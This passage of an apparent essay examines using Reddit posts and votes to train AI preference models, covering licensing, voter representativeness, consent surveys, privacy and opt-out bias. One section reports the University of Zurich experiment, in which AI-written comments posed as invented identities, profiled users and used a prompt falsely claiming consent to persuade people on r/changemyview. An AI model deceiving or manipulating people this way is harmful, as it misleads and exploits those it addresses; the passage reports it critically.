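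The gap matters because Reddit's audience has grown and become more international in recent years, and Li and colleagues found that models trained on old votes can quickly become less accurate on new ones. An audit of SHP is therefore a poor guide to the votes in a licensed dataset from 2026. If a representative panel disagreed with 20% of SHP's labels, it could disagree with 10% or 30% of the labels based on newer votes.

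Newer discussions also contain AI-generated marketing, which was probably rare when Stanford collected SHP. CJR reports that AI-generated answers now cite Reddit so often that some companies flood discussions with AI-generated posts to make their brands more visible. A licensee's model trained on these discussions could learn a company's opinion of its own products as if it were a customer's. Licensees may filter such posts out, but outsiders can't check how well the filtering works.

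Licensed data may be no more skewed than the old public data, and may well include more women, older people and people outside the United States. Reddit could also give licensees information that SHP lacks, such as separate counts of upvotes and downvotes. The full contracts aren't public, so researchers can't tell whether licensees receive these counts or use votes at all.

Restricted access is hardest on developers who want to publish their training data. A company that keeps its data secret can buy a licence and train on recent discussions. A university or open-model project may be unable to afford a licence, and a licence that forbids republication would stop it from releasing the dataset. Models with public training data are therefore likely to rely on older Reddit text or none, while the most widely used models may learn from discussions that no independent researcher can examine.

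Reddit could fill part of this gap without releasing anybody's words. For a random sample of comments from each large subreddit, it could publish the number of readers, upvotes and downvotes, along with rough age groups for voters whose age it knows. With these separate figures instead of only a combined score, researchers could estimate how much of a comment's lead came from more people seeing it. They would still need the text, or supervised access to it, to ask a representative panel whether it preferred the same comments.

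## Should public discussion be used to shape AI values without asking the people who wrote it?

Even if Reddit won both lawsuits and every AI company bought a licence, nobody would have asked the people who wrote the posts. Suppose a man uses an alias to ask a subreddit how to talk to his brother about the brother's drinking. Forty people reply, a few hundred vote, and a developer trains a reward model to favour the reply with the highest score. The developer may not have had permission to use the discussion. Someone who knows the brother might recognise the story. The model may then advise millions of people in a way that suits one forum's voters. These are separate problems, though people often argue about them as one. A licence would not protect the brother's privacy, and removing every name would not make the voters typical of the public.

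### The case for using it

People tell strangers things under an alias that they might not tell an interviewer. The experiment by Oswald and colleagues gives this some support, because participants knew that researchers were reading and wrote differently than they did elsewhere on Reddit. But if people are candid partly because they aren't thinking about researchers or AI companies, asking them first would lose some of the candour that makes the data useful.

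Posts also describe situations that survey designers wouldn't think to include. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) draws on 137,154 posts by 89,346 people in the subreddit. It acknowledges that these people are a poor proxy for all ChatGPT users, but argues that their posts are valuable feedback because outsiders can't see OpenAI's usage data. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) uses social media comments to track new harms from AI. One harm it lists is training on people's data without their consent, and its examples include a user who had just learned that an AI company had been training on a platform's comments for two years.

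Both works use posts to find out what problems people have. That is a good reason for collecting the man's question about his brother, but a weaker reason for using votes to choose the best answer. A developer could take the question from Reddit and ask recruited people to compare the answers, much as Stiennon and colleagues did with summaries.

Another argument for using public discussion is that it gives more people influence over AI values. If developers ignore it, models learn from whoever the developers pay, and 28 people supplied most of the feedback for one early Anthropic assistant. Reddit's voters are a far larger group, but they can't use their influence deliberately if they don't know they have it. Someone who upvotes a blunt reply to a confident cook has no chance to consider whether a chatbot should be equally blunt with a nervous beginner. The developer also still chooses the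 subreddits and the filters. Another option is to recruit a large group openly, as projects such as PRISM have done with over a thousand people who knew what they were rating.

### What do users think?

*Characterizing English Variation across Social Media Communities with BERT* (2021), which used the Pushshift archive, acknowledges that Reddit users typically don't know about research on their posts. Three surveys give some idea of how people react when asked.

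In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) asked members of the public and AI practitioners whether companies should be allowed to train models on public data without the copyright holders' explicit consent. The privacy group noyb (2025) commissioned the Gallup Institute to ask Meta users in Germany about the company's plan to train AI on their data. In *Who consents to sharing their tweets with researchers?*, Gaughan, Cernat and colleagues report how many X (formerly Twitter) users agreed to let researchers collect their posts and link them to their survey answers.

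| People asked | Number | Proposed use | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public, mostly in Europe | 212 | Companies train AI on public data without copyright holders' consent | 4% |
| AI academics and industry staff | 76 | The same | 31% |
| Meta users in Germany | 1,000 | Meta trains AI on their personal data | 7% |
| X users in five countries | 7,891 | Researchers collect their posts | 71% |

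The surveys differ too much for an exact comparison. The X users had already agreed to answer researchers' questions, so they were probably more willing than most to help with research. Loakman and Lin recruited volunteers through university mailing lists, social media and a survey-exchange site. noyb describes its sample as representative, but it was considering a class action against Meta and had an interest in the result. It reports that 7% of users "want" Meta to use their data, but some of the others may not mind. Still, the gap is so wide that people probably object more to companies training AI than to academic research. None of the surveys asked about votes or was designed to represent Reddit's users.

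In Loakman and Lin's survey, opposition reached 90% among the public and was 64% among practitioners. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners are more tolerant because finding and contacting rights holders is slow and expensive, and note that practitioners may also gain financially from faster development. They also give an argument for the practitioners' side, that a company required to get permission for everything would be at a disadvantage against competitors in countries with looser rules.

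*Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) used interviews to study what it calls reluctant data contributors, people who would withdraw their data from AI training if they had the information and opportunity. They include volunteer moderators of online communities. Some knew that companies were probably using their work but felt they had no say, and often the only way to refuse was to stop using the site. Interviews can't show how many people feel this way, but they show that people who keep posting haven't necessarily accepted this use of their work.

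### Whose permission counts?

Reddit's rules require developers to get permission from the company, rather than from the users who wrote the posts. *PETLP* (2025), a guide to handling social media data in AI research, quotes Reddit's developer pages as forbidding any model training "without explicit consent from Reddit". Surfshark (2026), which sells privacy software, compared social media sites and found that Reddit offered its users no way to opt out of AI training.

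Telling users about a change of terms wouldn't show that they agree to it. Meta notified people, but in noyb's survey only 40% of Instagram users remembered the notification in the app, and 39% of Facebook users remembered the email. Max Schrems, noyb's chairman, argues that Meta avoided asking for consent because it expected people to refuse. Meta says it has a "legitimate interest" in the data, a ground on which European law sometimes allows companies to use personal data without consent.

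Academic researchers usually don't need the writers' consent either. *r/ADHD* used archived posts without contacting anyone, so it didn't count as research on human subjects under US federal rules. A review found that *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' attachment to chatbots, didn't count either, even though its Reddit posts included disclosures about self-harm and some writers may have been minors.

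McMillan-Major, Osei and colleagues (2021), in *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models*, explain that the federal rules were written for direct interventions such as medical trials. The rules do not cover people whose text trains a model, even if the model later affects them. Metcalf and Crawford, whom the paper cites, consider this scope too narrow because the possible harms are similar, and they want data-driven work to go through a comparable ethical review.

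*From "a Fair Game" to "a Form of Covert Research"* (Hibbin, Samuel and Derrick, 2018) found large differences among ethics committee members in the United Kingdom over consent and risk in social media research. Practice among researchers also varies. *Remember the Human* (Fiesler, Zimmer and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 134 papers that used Reddit data and discussed the ethics of doing so, and found common concerns that included privacy, vulnerable groups and unintended consequences. Because the review only covered papers that discuss ethics, it shows what conscientious researchers worry about but can't show how often researchers consider ethics at all.

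### Can using the posts harm the writers?

People can trace a Reddit post without knowing its writer's name. In *Disguising Reddit sources and the efficacy of ethical research*, Reagle examined 22 research reports, 3 of which quoted Reddit posts word for word and 19 of which claimed to have reworded them. Using Reddit, Google and a specialised search service, Reagle found all 3 verbatim sources and 11 of the 19 reworded ones, according to the summary in *Reddit Research Ethics*. Someone whose post is traced could face harassment or have to abandon an alias they had used for years, even if their real name stays secret.

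This test concerned quotations in research reports, which draw attention to particular posts. In a training dataset, each post is harder to notice among hundreds of thousands of others, and a reward model trained on them outputs only a number, so it can't reproduce their text. The greater risk comes from publishing the dataset, since anyone can then search it for a legal or medical problem they recognise. Models trained to imitate the text may also repeat parts of it.

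*r/ADHD* paraphrased every excerpt and checked that searching for the paraphrase didn't turn up the original. A developer who publishes the full text of a preference dataset can't give writers that protection. Rewriting the posts with a language model, as Olmo 3's developers did to make flashcards, may help with privacy, but people voted on the original posts, so their votes might not apply to the rewritten ones.

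Deleting a post doesn't remove existing copies. The Hamburg data protection authority warned in *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) that a user's objection can prevent future training but can't reverse past training, because current technology can't remove the data's influence from a model.

Using a community's posts can harm the community as a whole even if it harms no single member. For example, a support forum may become less useful if its members share less because they suspect that companies are reading their posts. *Value Sensitive Design for Fair Online Recruitment* (2025), which studied job seekers' complaints about discrimination, follows advice from Fiesler and colleagues to weigh harms and benefits to communities as well as to individuals.

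### The University of Zurich experiment

Researchers linked to the University of Zurich went further than copying Reddit posts. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview under false identities to test whether language models could change people's minds in a real debate. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses the 1,532 comments in an archive that the moderators later released with Reddit's authorisation.

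For each post, language models wrote 16 possible replies, another model chose the most promising, and the researchers' system published it after a random delay. The researchers counted how often the original poster awarded a "delta", the subreddit's mark for an argument that changed their view. In one version of the experiment, a model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history. In another, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o that they had fine-tuned on comments from the same subreddit that had earned deltas.

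The accounts posed as, among others, a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43% of the comments included a claim to some identity or personal experience, and that 46% mentioned characteristics of the other person, such as age, religion or politics. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* published the instructions for the profiling model, which also falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, so the model needn't worry about ethics or privacy.

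The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the community on 26 April. In a statement quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers said they had checked every comment for harm and couldn't have run the study if they had disclosed that they were using AI. They thought the subject was important enough to justify breaking the subreddit's rules. They later apologised and decided not to publish their results.

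The university's ethics committee had called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and given the researchers non-binding advice to inform participants as much as possible and obey the platform's rules. After the moderators complained, the university said it had formally warned the lead researcher, but it also described the risks as minimal and the insights as important. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university later denied responsibility because the lead researcher had left before the experiment began. The committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

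Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. Casey Fiesler, who led the review of Reddit research, called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst said that study participants provide a service, so researchers must tell them about the risks, even low ones.

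One of the moderators told Retraction Watch that they were happy to give researchers data and help, especially those who asked first, but wouldn't accept anyone "actively manipulating members of the subreddit rather than simply observing data". The moderators contrasted the experiment with OpenAI's persuasion research, which used a downloaded copy of the subreddit's discussions.

This distinction is sound because someone who downloads a finished discussion doesn't deceive its participants or change what they read. The Zurich accounts did both, and may have made members less willing to trust that they are debating people. Objections to the deception therefore don't automatically apply to scraping. But the experiment shows how passive collection can lead to manipulation, because the researchers needed old comments to train one model and posting histories to profile people for another.

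### What would consent solve?

If Reddit explained AI training clearly to every user and all of them agreed, the writers' permission would no longer be in question. This would also reduce the harm, since people could avoid posting anything they didn't want in a dataset. But it wouldn't protect the man's brother, who never posted anything, or let users take back what a model had already learned. It also wouldn't make the votes more representative, because the same people would have cast the same votes.

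In practice, many people would refuse, and that could make the data less representative. Suppose a share $p$ of voters prefer reply A to reply B, and shares $c_A$ and $c_B$ of the two groups consent to the use of their votes. Among the votes that remain, the share for A is

$$\frac{p\,c_A}{p\,c_A+(1-p)\,c_B}$$

In a hypothetical vote, 60% of voters prefer a reply that tells the man to keep his brother's drinking private. If privacy-minded people are also less willing to share data, 5% of these voters might opt in, compared with 10% of the others. The private reply's share would then fall from 60% to 43%, and the label would change. An opt-out that few people use has much less effect. If 4% of those who prefer the private reply and 2% of the others withdrew, the share would fall only to 59.5%.

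The rates in this example are invented, but willingness to share data does differ between groups. In noyb's survey, 10% of men wanted Meta to use their data for AI, compared with 4% of women. At these rates, if a site had equal numbers of men and women and used data only from those who wanted it to, about 71% of its contributors would be men. Gaughan and colleagues found that X users who agreed to share their posts with researchers were on average younger, less worried about privacy and less attentive to politics than those who refused, though these differences varied by country and year.

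Widespread opt-outs can also skew the mix of sources that remain. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) examined robots.txt files, which websites use to set out what crawlers may copy. Among sites that had such a file, 60.0% of reputable news sites barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. If there were equal numbers of each to begin with, reputable sites would make up about 31% of the sites without such a ban.

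The number of people who opt out may depend more on the default setting than on what they want. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked more than 3.4 million websites in five European countries for signals that refuse AI training. When a website platform or hosting company turned the signal on by default, 60% to 95% of its sites carried it, compared with at most 2.1% when site owners had to turn it on themselves. If the same holds for people's posts, an opt-out buried in Reddit's settings would remove little data, but failing to use it would be poor evidence of agreement. Asking people first would give much better evidence, but the dataset would be smaller and probably more skewed.

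### Can a vote on Reddit speak for the public?

Someone who upvotes a cooking tip is judging that tip for readers of that subreddit. A developer can reasonably treat the vote as evidence of what cooks find useful, but the voter hasn't expressed a view on how AI should behave or authorised the developer to decide that for everyone. Such evidence may be enough for cooking tips, but it is a much weaker basis for deciding how a chatbot should discuss religion, or when it should tell somebody that they are to blame for a quarrel. Developers shouldn't claim to speak for the public on those questions unless the public has had a chance to answer them.

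Better consent on Reddit doesn't help people who don't use the site, because nobody asks their permission and they have no votes to withhold. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) proposes assemblies in which users and non-users would hear evidence, deliberate and decide together whether a company may use a body of data. In an imagined case, an assembly refuses to let a social media company train image generators on old uploads, partly because people couldn't have foreseen this use when they accepted the terms. The assembly also considers people who appear in somebody else's uploads, who are in much the same position as the brother.

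Approval by an assembly whose members were chosen fairly would give the use of Reddit data a better claim to public consent than an individual user's click can. The Reddit votes would still come from the same people. An assembly couldn't judge hundreds of thousands of preference pairs, but it could decide which subjects developers may rely on votes for and which they should ask the public about directly.
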